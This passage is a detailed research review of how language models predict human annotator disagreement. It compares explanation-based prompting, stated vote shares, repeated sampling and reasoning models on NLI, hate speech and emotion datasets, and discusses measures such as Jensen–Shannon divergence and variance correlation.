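Chen and colleagues suggest that Llama 3's smoother distributions may also have helped, since smoother labels often make training more robust, but their additional tests provide little evidence for this. When they sharpened Llama 3's output by lowering the temperature from 20 to 10 and then 5, RoBERTa's F1 barely changed (0.621, 0.616 and 0.623).

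Distance correlation is not a complete explanation either. The four annotators' labels and Llama 3's unaided output have similar correlations (0.688 and 0.677), but the classifier trained on the labels performed better. Chen and colleagues also introduced the measure after seeing the discrepancy it was meant to explain, so results from another model are a useful check.

### Explanations written by a model

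Those results came from a follow-up. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *A Rose by Any Other Name*, asked whether a model could write the explanations itself. For each item, they had the model list all possible explanations for each of the three labels. In the label-guided version, they selected explanations to match the annotators' votes, such as three for entailment and one for neutral. In the label-free version, they used one explanation per label. These are the distances from the 100 votes:

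| Added to the prompt | Llama 3 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.284 | 0.289 |
| Annotators' labels and explanations | 0.269 | 0.223 |
| Annotators' labels, model's explanations | 0.266 | 0.226 |
| One model-written explanation per label | 0.310 | 0.275 |

Llama 3 starts at 0.284 instead of 0.260 because this experiment converted its scores without a temperature. The model's explanations worked about as well as the annotators', as long as people's votes determined which labels the explanations supported. Without those votes, the explanations made Llama 3 do worse than it did with none, probably because they supported every label equally and so pushed its predictions towards a uniform distribution. A model can apparently replace the annotators' explanations more easily than their labels.

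The GPT-4o results also support the argument about distance correlation. With human explanations, GPT-4o came much closer to the votes than Llama 3 did (0.223 against 0.269), but the two models had almost the same distance correlation (0.769 and 0.771). RoBERTa's test F1 was also almost the same whether it was trained on GPT-4o's outputs (0.617) or Llama 3's (0.616).

The best evidence that the content of explanations matters comes from a test with irrelevant ones. The researchers gradually replaced the annotators' explanations with explanations from other items that supported the same label. As they did, Llama 3's distributions moved away from the votes and clustered near the centre, and classifiers trained on those distributions got worse. The test shows that the model's output depends on more than the labels, but it doesn't measure how much a good explanation adds to a label, because an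 irrelevant explanation may do more harm than a missing one.

Plausibility mattered less. One person judged whether each of 1,581 Llama 3 explanations, covering 100 items, was faithful to the text and gave relevant support for a label. The researchers then replaced over half of the human explanations with either accepted or rejected ones. The distance was 0.274 with accepted explanations and 0.271 to 0.273 with rejected ones, compared with 0.275 for human explanations alone. These differences are too small to show that rejected explanations are better, but there is no sign that a reader's approval predicts usefulness.

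*Understanding and Predicting Human Label Variation in Natural Language Inference through Explanation* (2023) cites earlier evidence that people are biased against explanations for labels they disagree with. A single checker may therefore reject a sound explanation for a minority label, and a model needs such explanations to represent disagreement.

### Measuring how much the explanations vary

Another option is to measure how much a model's explanations differ from one another, as *Uncertain (Mis)Takes at LeWiDi-2025* (Staliūnaitė and Vlachos, 2025) did for a competition based on VariErr NLI. The task was to predict what share of the four annotators accepted each label after the second round. In one item, the premise is that a king "built himself a palace" the next year, and the hypothesis is that the palace took only one year to build. Half the annotators accepted entailment, three quarters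 accepted neutral and none accepted contradiction. The shares can add up to more than one because an annotator could accept several labels.

Staliūnaitė and Vlachos had a small Llama 3 model write explanations for every label and sampled 128 per item. They put two explanations in the same cluster only if another model judged that each entailed the other. They calculated the semantic entropy, which applies the usual entropy formula to the clusters instead of the labels. It is 0 if all the explanations mean the same thing and 0.69 if they fall into two equally likely clusters. They calculated it for each label, each pair of labels and all three together, and a trained predictor combined these seven values with a numerical representation of the texts.

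The system tied for first place with a test set error of 0.31, measured as the Manhattan distance (the sum of absolute differences). Always predicting the most frequent answer gave 0.59. Removing the entropy values raised the error on the development set from 0.37 to 0.54, the largest effect of any component. A version that used only entropy did best on the development set but not on the test set, which the researchers attribute to overfitting.

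This is good evidence that variation among explanations helps predict which labels people accept, but weaker evidence that entropy measures ambiguity. Two explanations can give unrelated reasons for the same label. Neither then entails the other, so the entropy rises even though they agree on the label. To train the model that compares explanations, Staliūnaitė and Vlachos treated human explanations for the same label as entailing each other. This reduces the problem, but the clusters then partly reflect the labels people had already given.

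### Reasons taken from a model's reasoning

The methods above ask a model to defend a given label, even one that makes no sense for the item. A reasoning model often considers several answers before choosing one, and *Threading the Needle* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) drew explanations from this reasoning. A model extracted statements for and against each label from the reasoning of DeepSeek R1 or QwQ 32B. Because the extracting model sometimes paraphrased or invented text, the researchers replaced each statement with the closest matching clause in the original reasoning.

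They gave the results to smaller models and compared the models' answers with people's. The table shows results on VariErr NLI with a small Qwen model. Kendall's τ measures how closely two rankings of the labels agree, from −1 for reversed orders to 1 for identical ones.

| Explanations given to Qwen | Total variation distance | Kendall's τ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.278 | 0.497 |
| Supporting statements from DeepSeek R1 | 0.260 | 0.605 |
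| Supporting statements from QwQ | 0.255 | 0.610 |
| Annotators' explanations | 0.245 | 0.741 |

The statements improved the ranking much more than they improved the distance. Human explanations did best on both, but they had an advantage because they reflected the labels people had chosen.

On two sets of commonsense questions, the human comments made the rankings worse than they were with no explanations, while the models' statements improved them. The researchers note that people had left fewer and vaguer comments on these questions, and often didn't link them clearly to an answer.

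Supporting statements worked better alone than together with opposing ones, and opposing statements alone made results worse. The reasoning models were often vague when they rejected a label. This is a drawback for anyone who wants to explain why annotators disagreed, since their objections to each other's labels may be the most informative part of the explanation.

A trained annotator also marked the relevant passages in ten pieces of reasoning from each dataset. After the replacement step, the extracted statements closely matched these passages. This comparison supports the claim that the method finds what a model wrote, but it doesn't test whether annotators had the same considerations in mind.

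### Imitating one annotator

*Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model could imitate one annotator's labels and explanations, which makes sense only if annotators have consistent habits. Annotators do have recognizable habits, but a single explanation shows little of them. The researchers removed as much of the item's own content as they could from the explanations, then trained a classifier to identify which of VariErr's four annotators had written each one. It was right 56.5% of the time from a single explanation (chance is 25%) and 96.4% from an average of 50.

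Next, they tried to reproduce those habits with small Qwen and Llama models. Some prompts contained 50 of an annotator's earlier answers, a written profile of the annotator, or both. The researchers also fine-tuned a separate version of each model for every annotator. Finally, they trained these versions on pairs of explanations for the same item and label, with the target annotator's explanation marked as preferred and a colleague's as rejected. Both explanations were valid, so the models had to learn what was typical of the target annotator.

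Training worked better than prompting. With Qwen, the best prompt matched the annotator's label 54.5% of the time, compared with 63.8% after fine-tuning and 62.7% after the additional training on pairs. But the explanations for single items remained hard to attribute. When another model picked which of the four annotators' answers an output most resembled, it chose the intended annotator 28.2% of the time for the best prompt and 32.8% after all the training. On a paraphrase task like the one with the alien questions, it chose the intended annotator 56.0% of the time after all the training.

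In one example from the study, the premise is "He's a bad lot" and the hypothesis is that he is dishonest. The annotator had written that bad people can be honest or dishonest. The fine-tuned model wrote that he might also be a good person, which misses the point. After training on pairs, the model distinguished being bad from being dishonest, as the annotator had. Two people who compared 50 samples ranked this version highest for qualities such as coherence and similarity to the annotator.

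However, a model can imitate an annotator's style without giving the annotator's reasons. Simple features such as length and word choice identified the writer of a single explanation 50.2% of the time. The researchers caution that their measure combines writing habits with ways of interpreting the text. They also note that training can exaggerate an annotator's habits, which makes the output easier to recognize than the annotator's own writing but no more authentic.

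### Are the stated reasons the real ones?

Even an annotator's own explanation may not be the real reason for a label. In many older collections, one person chose a label and another explained it, so the explanation could not reliably show the first person's thinking. VariErr's annotators explained their own choices, and *From Ground Truth to Measurement* argues that their explanations therefore capture reasoning at the time of labelling rather than a later rationalization. The timing helps, but someone can still choose by intuition and find a justification a few seconds later. When the annotators saw their own explanations again, they did not endorse about one in nine.

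In *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI*, Jiang, Tan and de Marneffe (2023) collected at least ten explanations for each of 122 items and found that people sometimes chose the same label for different reasons. They also prompted language models to write explanations. Some were valid and informative, but others were implausible and failed to support the label. Those models are old, so the result is a poor guide to how convincing a current model's explanations would be.

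Hong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Agree, Disagree, Explain*, also found the opposite pattern, in which people give similar reasons for different labels. They sorted the explanations in VariErr and in Jiang and colleagues' data into eight categories, such as factual knowledge or something the premise does not mention. In VariErr, agreement on the category was 0.76 when all four annotators chose the same label and 0.56 when they split two to two. In Jiang and colleagues' data, the figures were 0.62 and 0.60, so annotators' reasons were about as similar when they disagreed about the label as when they agreed.

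In one of their examples, two annotators both point out that the premise doesn't mention something, but one chooses neutral and the other contradiction. Their explanations describe what they noticed, but they disagree about what follows from it. Similarly, the annotators of the Krugman pair agree that Krugman writes a column but disagree about whether that is enough to rule out novels. A model could reproduce all four explanations without identifying that underlying question, which a sentence in the guidelines might settle.

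Annotators' personal habits may also contribute to disagreement. One VariErr annotator based 44% of their explanations on missing information, while another used background knowledge and inference in 30% of cases, about twice as often as the first. Fully explaining a disagreement may therefore require describing the annotators as well as the text.

One way to test a stated reason is to change the evidence. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (Riedler, Orth and colleagues, 2026) did this with 225 inference pairs whose premises were image captions. Five annotators judged each pair, first with the caption and later with the image itself. If people disagreed mainly because the caption left something out, the image should have reduced the disagreement. Disagreement fell for 63 pairs but rose for 85, and the average change was too small to distinguish from zero. This suggests that supplying missing information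 often doesn't resolve disagreement, but it doesn't refute explanations that cite missing information, because images can be ambiguous too.

Riedler and colleagues then looked at items where the pattern of disagreement had changed. They compared 850 pairs of explanations, each pair from a single annotator, with one explanation for the caption and one for the image. In 157 pairs, the annotator kept the same label but gave a different reason. Label distributions can't show such changes, so a model could match the votes perfectly for both the caption and the image without tracking the annotators' reasons.

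The annotators also rated their confidence from 1 to 6. With captions, the average was 5.4 on unanimous items and 4.7 on items split three to two. People were a little less sure when others disagreed with them, but in most splits each side seems to have held its reading with some confidence. So an explanation that attributes such a split to hesitant annotators would usually be wrong, even if it fit the votes well.

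## Asking models what share of annotators would choose a label

Describing the task and asking a model what share of annotators would call a comment hateful is simpler than also giving it guidelines or annotators' explanations. Ni and colleagues ran the widest test of this approach, without giving the models annotators' explanations or information about who the annotators were. They concluded that asking for the share works better than asking the model repeatedly and counting its answers, and that reasoning models predict the share poorly when annotators are sharply divided. The evidence for the first conclusion is fairly strong, but the second depends on how they chose the divided items and what they compared the reasoning models with.

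### Five datasets and sixty setups

The five datasets cover three tasks. In the Gab Hate Corpus, annotators judged whether social media posts contain hate speech. In HelpSteer2, annotators chose the more helpful of two chatbot replies. The other three come from GoEmotions, a collection of posts labelled for emotion. Ni and colleagues turned it into yes-or-no questions about positive, negative and ambiguous emotions. Every item had at least four annotators.

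For each dataset, they drew 1,000 random items and a separate set of 200 disputed ones. On each disputed item, at least two annotators disagreed with the majority, and the minority label received between a third and half of the votes.

They compared three reasoning settings. In the first two, an RLHF model, meaning a chatbot tuned on human preferences, either answered directly or reasoned step by step first. The third used what they call RLVR models, which reason at length by default and are tuned by reinforcement learning on answers that a program can check. They tested five model sizes, from 8 billion to 671 billion parameters. The largest pair was DeepSeek-V3 and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. The other four "RLVR" models are Llama and Qwen models that DeepSeek trained to imitate R1's written reasoning, without the same reinforcement learning.

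Ni and colleagues got a distribution from each model in two ways. They either had it state the share of annotators who would choose a label, or had it answer ten times which label annotators would most likely choose and counted the answers. Prompts came with or without five solved examples. For hate speech, the example posts had shares of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. Combining the two methods and two kinds of prompt with three reasoning settings and five model sizes gave 60 setups.

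Every prompt included guidelines that the annotators had probably seen, taken from the dataset's original paper, and an instruction to consider ambiguous wording and cultural context. The experiment can't show how much the guidelines helped because no prompt left them out.

### Two measures that can disagree

Let *p* be the share of annotators who answered yes to an item and *p̂* the model's forecast. Distributional alignment is the average gap between them over *n* items:

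$$\text{DistAlign} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} |p_i - \hat{p}_i|$$

Despite the name, lower is better. With two labels, it equals the average total variation distance, so "distance" below refers to this measure.

Variance correlation measures whether the model expects more disagreement on the items that divided people more. The variance of a yes-or-no vote is *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0 when everyone agrees and 0.25 for an even split. The measure is the ordinary (Pearson) correlation between the annotators' variances and the model's:

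$$\text{VarCorr} = \text{Corr}\bigl(p_i(1-p_i),\ \hat{p}_i(1-\hat{p}_i)\bigr)$$

Ni and colleagues show with two items that the measures can favour different forecasts:

| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Distance | Variance correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators | 0.33 | 0.40 | | |
| Forecast A | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.07 | −1 |
| Forecast B | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.09 | 1 |

Forecast A is closer to the votes, but it has the first item as the more divided one, which is the wrong way round. Forecast B is further away on average and gets the order right. (With only two items the correlation is always 1 or −1 unless a variance is constant, so real values are much less extreme.)

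Variance correlation ignores which label most annotators chose. A forecast of 0.8 has the same variance as a true share of 0.2, so it would get full credit on that item. The measure works for choosing the most contested comments to send to human reviewers, but distance is better for someone who needs the split itself.

### Stated shares against repeated answers

Ni and colleagues compared stated shares with repeated sampling in 120 matched pairs of setups, leaving out the 671-billion-parameter models because of the cost.

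| Measure | Stated share did better |
|---|---|
| Variance correlation, random items | 95.0% |
| Distance, random items | 92.5% |
| Distance, disputed items | 98.3% |
| F1 for the majority label, random items | 28.3% |

The two methods could differ greatly in distance. On disputed items, Llama 3.3 70B, answering directly without examples, had an average distance of 0.273 across the five datasets when it stated the share of annotators choosing a label, and 0.467 when it answered ten times.

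The comparison is unfair to sampling because the model was asked for a share in one prompt, but in the sampling prompt it was asked how most annotators would label the item. A model that had an accurate estimate of a 60/40 split and followed the sampling prompt perfectly would give the majority label all ten times, for a distance of 0.4. The high distances on disputed items are about what ten identical answers would produce. The wording also helps explain why sampling was better at predicting the majority label.

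Sampling matches survey results poorly even when each answer stands for one person. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, gave GPT-4o 100 questions from US opinion surveys. The model answered each question as 100 different people, described by traits such as age, education and party, and separately stated how the population would answer. The average total variation distance from the survey results was 0.46 for the simulated people and 0.22 for the stated distribution. When Jang, Kim and Lee repeated some prompts 50 times, 57% of the combinations of person and question produced the same answer every time. Shuffling the answer options and rewording the question lowered the sampling error to 0.36, still well above 0.22.

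Jang and colleagues also tested newer models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, on artificial distributions given in the prompt. When asked to draw one answer at a time, five models missed the target by more than 0.20 in 21 of 25 cases. When asked to write a list of 20 draws at once, they came within 0.05 every time. This is good evidence that newer models still have trouble sampling from a distribution they can write down. Because the prompt gave the distribution, the test doesn't show whether the models can predict how people divide.

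Tuning seems to be a large part of why sampled answers vary too little. Jang and colleagues followed an open model, OLMo-2, through its training and found that its average sampling error rose from 0.236 before tuning to 0.321 after training on example replies, 0.411 after preference tuning and 0.442 after reinforcement learning on checkable answers. The last stage added the least error, so reasoning-style training is unlikely to be the main cause.

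*BehaviorBench* (2026), a set of behavioural science tasks, also found that stated distributions tend to be more accurate than simulated ones. The main exceptions were models built for behavioural data. One of them, Centaur-70B, ranked second on simulated distributions and last on stated ones, so the better method depends on what a model was trained to do.

Juroš and colleagues had recommended repeated sampling instead for their Croatian headlines, but they judged it by F1 for the majority label. Ni and colleagues also found sampling better at predicting the majority label, so the two papers' results conflict much less than their conclusions. The recommendation from Juroš and colleagues also depended heavily on one weak model, the seven-billion-parameter Neural Chat, which did much worse when asked how six annotators would vote. They suspected that it had not understood the request. GPT-4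 did about equally well with both methods.

A model's stated shares can be accurate without matching how the model itself would answer. *Speak vs. Know* (2026) compared stated shares with token probabilities on questions from the World Values Survey, an international opinion survey. When three models predicted the opinion of a particular group, the most likely answer differed between the two methods on 37% of questions. A developer who checks a model's stated shares and then uses its ordinary answers as labels may get labels that don't match those shares.

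*Beyond Hard Labels* (Wang and Li, 2026) tested the most recent models in these comparisons on text annotation. GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3-32B were asked to state the probability that each label was appropriate, with reasoning turned off. On two datasets, all three models' stated probabilities were closer to annotators' votes than the top label alone. For Claude Sonnet 5 on news sentences, the Jensen–Shannon divergence from the votes was 0.130 with the probabilities and 0.259 with the label. This is an easy test to pass, because a less certain answer will often be closer to a divided vote than a fully certain one.

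It is more informative to compare sentences that a model gave the same label. Among news sentences that a model called factual, and among those it called opinion, a higher probability generally accompanied a larger share of annotators who agreed. There was no such trend for sentences it called mixed, where a forecast of disagreement might be most useful. This does not replicate Ni and colleagues' experiment on current models, because Wang and Li did not ask what share of annotators would choose each label or compare stated probabilities with repeated samples.

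### What reasoning does to the forecasts

The table below averages Ni and colleagues' scores for stated shares over all five datasets and five model sizes. Better scores have higher variance correlation and lower distance.

| Setting | Variance correlation, random items | Distance, random items | Distance, disputed items |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF, direct answer | 0.224 | 0.254 | 0.260 |
| RLHF, step by step | 0.235 | 0.235 | 0.211 |
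| RLVR | 0.240 | 0.228 | 0.246 |
| RLHF, direct answer, five examples | 0.189 | 0.263 | 0.243 |
| RLHF, step by step, five examples | 0.228 | 0.243 | 0.238 |
| RLVR, five examples | 0.244 | 0.233 | 0.264 |

Step-by-step reasoning helped the RLHF models. It improved variance correlation in 64% of 50 matched comparisons. It reduced distance in 72% of comparisons on random items and 70% on disputed items. But on disputed items, the benefit came almost entirely from prompts without examples, where reasoning reduced distance in 24 of 25 comparisons, compared with 11 of 25 for prompts with examples.

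Ni and colleagues report that RLVR models won only 18% of 50 comparisons on disputed items, but their per-model scores show that a win required beating both versions of the matching RLHF model. The RLVR model beat the version told to reason step by step in 11 of the 50 comparisons, and the version that answered directly in 25. On these items, then, RLVR models did about as well as RLHF models that answered directly, and clearly worse than those told to reason.

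On random items, the RLVR models did slightly better on average than either RLHF setting, with a lower distance than both in 62% of comparisons. They were also about as good as step-by-step RLHF models at identifying which items divide people, with a higher variance correlation in 26 of 50 comparisons. These results therefore don't support a warning against using reasoning models wherever disagreement matters.

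Comparing DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3 also complicates the claim that reinforcement learning on checkable answers causes the weakness. R1 is the only model in the RLVR group that was trained this way directly. On disputed items, it was closer to the votes than V3 with step-by-step reasoning in 6 of 10 comparisons, whereas the four models trained to imitate R1 won only 5 of 40. R1's variance correlation was lower than V3's in 8 of 10 comparisons, so R1 was not better on both measures. But the imitation models account for nearly all of the gap on disputed items, so that gap could have as much to do with how they learned to reason as with the original reward.

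Forcing RLVR models to think longer made little difference. Ni and colleagues extended a model's reasoning by replacing the marker that ends it with the word "Wait", either once or twice. They compared each version with normal endings on four measures, and only one of the eight comparisons was statistically significant. In that comparison, extending the reasoning once reduced the distance on random items in 65% of cases.

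### Why caution pays on disputed items

Ni and colleagues chose the disputed items by how annotators voted, and the minority has at least a third of the vote on every one. A forecast of 50% for every item would therefore never be off by more than 0.167. For the shares that models stated on these items, only 5 of the 150 average distances are below 0.167, so most of the prompts did worse than always forecasting 50%.

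Such a rule would be useless in practice because it couldn't identify disputed items. It would have large errors on the random items, since annotators agreed about many of them. Models score well on the disputed set mainly by keeping their forecasts near the middle, whether or not they can identify what makes an item contentious.

Having few votes per item makes this problem worse. If 80% of a large population would choose a label, five random annotators will split three to two about a quarter of the time. Some items with fairly broad agreement in the population probably ended up in the disputed set by chance, and a model that correctly forecast 80% on these would look overconfident.

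RLVR models may do well on random items and badly on disputed ones because their forecasts are more extreme. Ni and colleagues found signs of this when they read the outputs of DeepSeek-R1 and V3. V3's forecast had higher variance than R1's in 87.5% of the cases they analysed, meaning it was closer to an even split. They say this helps explain the results on both kinds of item.

### Do reasoning models assume that everyone reads the rules alike?

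Ni and colleagues also propose a more specific cause. They sampled 40 items on which R1 and V3 had given very different forecasts, half of them disputed and half with low disagreement, and read the models' reasoning. In 85% of cases, R1 concentrated on the guidelines and treated annotators as if they would all apply them objectively and in the same way. V3 concentrated on how people with different backgrounds might react. Both models had instructions to consider the guidelines and the reactions of different people.

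One post mocks "the left" for its reaction to a Supreme Court justice's retirement. R1's response did not treat the left as a protected group, so it gave little reason for annotators to call posts like this hateful. V3's response included the possibility that people on the left might find such language offensive. Ni and colleagues suggest that training on mathematics and code, where a problem has one correct answer, leads RLVR models to focus on the less debatable parts of a prompt.

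The guidelines for the Gab posts list profanity as a sign of hate speech even when it isn't directed at anyone. If a model made forecasts as if every annotator followed this literally, it would predict near-unanimous hate labels for any post with a swear word. Many annotators presumably wouldn't label every such post as hate speech, so the forecasts could be too high.

However, the 40 items are weak evidence for the explanation. Ni and colleagues selected them because the two models disagreed, so the items can't be used to estimate how often this kind of reasoning occurs elsewhere. The two models are also a poor choice for explaining why RLVR models are worse on disputed items. The inspected items came from the hate speech data, and a similar check used the data on positive emotions. On the disputed items in both datasets, R1 was closer to the votes than either version of V3, with and without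 examples.

Some other observations don't fit either. R1-type models tended to give high hate speech scores to posts expressing conservative views, although annotators generally agreed that these posts were not hateful and the guidelines don't mention such views. V3-type models often reacted to surface features such as capital letters. For the post "DEFEND EUROPA", which no annotator had labelled hateful, an RLHF model reasoning step by step forecast 0.6 and its RLVR counterpart forecast 0.3. The RLHF model's forecast implied more disagreement, but the RLVR model's was closer to the annotators' labels.

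Removing the guidelines would directly test Ni and colleagues' explanation. If they are right, RLVR models' forecasts should become noticeably less extreme, and RLHF models' forecasts should change less. A second test could be to move each model's forecasts towards 50% by an amount fitted on separate items. If the gap on disputed items disappeared, general overconfidence would be enough to explain it.

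Other work suggests that reasoning models do consider alternatives, at least on some tasks. *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences* (2026) examined models' reasoning about how likely a conclusion is, and found that 90 of 100 sampled chains explicitly considered alternative scenarios. The chains also tended to be longer for items that people were less certain about, with a correlation of 0.50 for Gemini 3. Neither result shows that the models turn these alternatives into accurate forecasts, and the task did not involve applying someone else's rules.

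The choice of reward may matter more than whether a model is trained with reinforcement learning. *SHALA-LLM* uses reinforcement learning too, but it rewards a model when its stated probabilities match the annotators' votes, so when annotators disagree, the model is rewarded for predicting the split.

### Comparing a model with itself before and after reasoning

RLVR and RLHF models differ in training as well as reasoning, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning. *Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by testing seven open reasoning models on three parts of ChaosNLI, before and after the models reasoned. It used the probabilities that the models assigned to the answer letters instead of asking them what share of annotators would choose a label.

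The models' predicted distributions were closer to the annotators' votes after reasoning in 19 of 21 combinations of model and dataset. This sometimes happened even when the top answer became less accurate. On the MultiNLI pairs, Qwen3's accuracy fell from 0.688 to 0.644, but its average Jensen–Shannon divergence from the votes improved from 0.093 to 0.080. The gains may be somewhat inflated, because answering without reasoning is unusual for a model trained to reason first.

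Chen and colleagues then gave each model reasoning that the other models had written. On the MultiNLI pairs, the choice of reasoning text accounted for 99.5% of the variation in accuracy. It accounted for only 8.7% of the variation in divergence from the annotators' votes, while the choice of model reading the text accounted for 83.3%. When they cut the reasoning off at different points, it became the main influence on the top answer only when the cutoff was near the end.

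They conclude that reasoning determines which answer comes first but has little effect on how the remaining probability is divided. The first finding is partly due to format, since the reasoning often ends by naming an answer that the next model only has to repeat. The second is more relevant to disagreement, because a chain of thought can cover a minority reading at length without changing how much probability that reading gets.

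These results are compatible with those of Ni and colleagues. Reasoning can improve a model's distribution compared with its own unreasoned answer, even if that model still does worse on divided items than an ordinary chatbot told to reason. The studies also measured different things, because token probabilities after reasoning are not forecasts of how other people will vote.

### Examples, model size and training on votes

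Adding five solved examples made forecasts worse more often than better. Over 75 comparisons, they improved variance correlation in 45.3% and the distance on disputed items in 37.3%. The effect varied widely between datasets. On the Gab posts, examples improved both measures on random items in 12 of 15 comparisons. On HelpSteer2 they made the distance worse in all 15, for both random and disputed items, and on ambiguous emotions they helped in only 2 of 15. (The paper's text names positive emotions as the second harmed dataset, but its results suggest it was ambiguous emotions.) Ni and colleagues could not explain the variation, so a developer would have to test examples on their own task.

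Larger models were generally better, especially at predicting the majority label. Majority-label scores rose with size in 87% of 30 settings, compared with 73% for variance correlation and 57% for distance on disputed items. The models came from different families, though, so size was not the only difference. On random items labelled for negative emotions, Qwen 32B answering directly had a distance of 0.198 without examples, while DeepSeek-V3, about twenty times as large, had 0.307.

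Ni and colleagues also trained two small text models, ModernBERT and DeBERTa, to predict vote shares from 1,250 to 2,000 items per dataset. The table compares the better of the two on each measure with the best of 30 setups that prompted a model to state the shares. Picking the best setup after seeing the test scores favours prompting.

| Dataset | Variance correlation, best prompt | Variance correlation, trained | Distance on disputed items, best prompt | Distance on disputed items, trained |
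|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | 0.230 | 0.020 | 0.170 | 0.094 |
| Gab hate speech | 0.461 | 0.554 | 0.180 | 0.246 |
| Positive emotions | 0.274 | 0.336 | 0.178 | 0.148 |
| Negative emotions | 0.444 | 0.530 | 0.159 | 0.153 |
| Ambiguous emotions | 0.183 | 0.289 | 0.156 | 0.138 |

The small models did better than the prompted models on both measures for all three kinds of emotion. On HelpSteer2, their predictions were much closer to the votes on disputed items, but their variance correlation was almost zero, so they had learned almost nothing about which pairs of replies people disagree on. They probably predicted something near 50% for most pairs, which is enough to score well on items selected because annotators were divided. The prompted models were better at recognizing disagreement on this dataset, even though they hadn't seen any of the votes.

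On the Gab posts, by contrast, the small models had the higher variance correlation, but on disputed posts their forecasts were further from the votes than the best prompt's. Most posts in that dataset are not hateful, so a model trained on a random sample will tend to forecast a low share of hateful votes, even for posts that split annotators evenly.

The best prompt's variance correlation was 0.461, which accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in how divided the annotators were. Some of the rest is noise that no model could predict, because each item had so few votes. But small trained models had higher correlations on four of the five datasets, so the prompts missed some disagreement that can be predicted from the texts.

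## Repeated answers as a stand-in for annotators

A developer may sample ten answers from one model and use a seven-to-three split among them to forecast how annotators would vote. Ni and colleagues found that a model's explicit estimate of the vote shares is usually closer to people's votes than these counts are. The counts could still help developers predict where people will disagree if the model's answers changed mainly on the texts that divide people.

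### An early test on inference items

In *Can Large Language Models Capture Dissenting Human Voices?*, Lee, An and Thorne (2023) compared nine language models with the 100 votes per item in ChaosNLI. They estimated each model's label distribution either from the token probabilities of the answer options or by sampling many answers and counting them, as if each query went to a new annotator. In a trial on 300 items, GPT-3's average total variation distance from the votes was almost the same with both methods (0.345 and 0.349). This is unsurprising because GPT-3 replied with only an option's number, without reasoning first.

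GPT-3 was far too certain. Its entropy was below 0.1 on most items, while people's was mostly between 0.8 and 1.0 on the SNLI and MultiNLI pairs. On the 100 items with the most disagreement, the distance between its answers and the annotators' votes was 0.494. Stable Vicuna, a weaker chatbot, came much closer (0.240), but it was uncertain about most items, whether or not people disagreed on them. When Lee and colleagues sorted items by the reasons people disagreed, they saw no relationship between the models' entropy and people's. All nine models are now long out of date.

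### Two measures of a mismatch

Later work often uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD), which compares two distributions *p* and *q* with their midpoint *m*:

$$\text{JSD}(p,q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_k p_k \log_2\frac{p_k}{m_k} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_k q_k \log_2\frac{q_k}{m_k}, \qquad m_k = \frac{p_k+q_k}{2}$$

Suppose two of four annotators label a sarcastic comment "amusement" and two label it "annoyance", but a model answers "amusement" all ten times it is asked. The midpoint of the two distributions is 0.75 "amusement" and 0.25 "annoyance". The Kullback-Leibler divergence from the midpoint is 0.208 for the annotators and 0.415 for the model, and the average of the two is the Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD), 0.31. The JSD ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no label in common. Some papers, including the one by Lee and colleagues, report its square root, which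 would be 0.56 here, so their figures aren't comparable with the ones below.

Like the variance correlation that Ni and colleagues used, an entropy correlation is high when a model's answers are most divided on the texts people disagree about most. The annotators' entropy in this example is 1 bit.

| Model's ten answers | JSD | Model's entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Amusement 10 | 0.31 | 0 |
| Amusement 5, annoyance 5 | 0 | 1 |
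| Joy 5, love 5 | 1 | 1 |

The last model has the right entropy but chose only emotions that no annotator saw.

### 640,000 answers about emotions

Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used both measures on four models in *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty*. They took 2,000 Reddit comments from GoEmotions, which has 28 categories and three to five annotators per comment. All annotators agreed on a quarter of these comments, and no two annotators shared a label on another quarter. They also used 2,000 sentences from EmoBank, where people rate emotional content on three scales from 1 to 5.

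Each model answered ten times per text at each of four sampling temperatures (0, 0.3, 0.7 and 1), which makes 640,000 answers in total. At temperature 0 a model always picks the likeliest token, and at 1 it samples from its unmodified probabilities. For comparison, the researchers included a version of RoBERTa fine-tuned on GoEmotions. These are the GoEmotions results:

| Model | JSD, all answers | Entropy correlation, all answers | Same, temperature 0 | Same, temperature 1 |
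|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.558 | 0.228 | 0.216 | 0.209 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.587 | 0.204 | 0.146 | 0.207 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.584 | 0.219 | 0.161 | 0.203 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.453 | 0.235 | 0.114 | 0.210 |
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 0.299 | 0.471 | – | – |

Some divergence is unavoidable, because even a perfect forecast would differ from a sample of three to five votes. RoBERTa's scores suggest that the comments contain more information about disagreement than the four models' answers capture. But its lead may be somewhat inflated, because Inoshita and colleagues drew the comments from the whole corpus and don't mention leaving out the ones RoBERTa had trained on.

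The correlations are also weaker evidence about repeated sampling than they seem. The prompt told the models to select every emotion that applies, so even a single answer could have an entropy above zero if it listed several emotions. GPT-5.4-mini's entropy correlation was slightly higher at temperature 0, where its ten answers should be nearly identical, than at temperature 1. Its useful signal seems to have been the number of emotions it listed, with the variation between answers adding nothing. Randomness did help the other three models, especially Qwen3-8B.

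Much of the divergence has little to do with uncertainty. On comments where every annotator chose the same emotion, the models' average JSD still ranged from 0.31 for Qwen to 0.56 for Llama, compared with 0.10 for RoBERTa. A model has a JSD of 0.31 when it gives the unanimous label only half its probability, so the models must often have chosen emotions that no annotator did. The paper's title somewhat overstates how well the models capture the labels.

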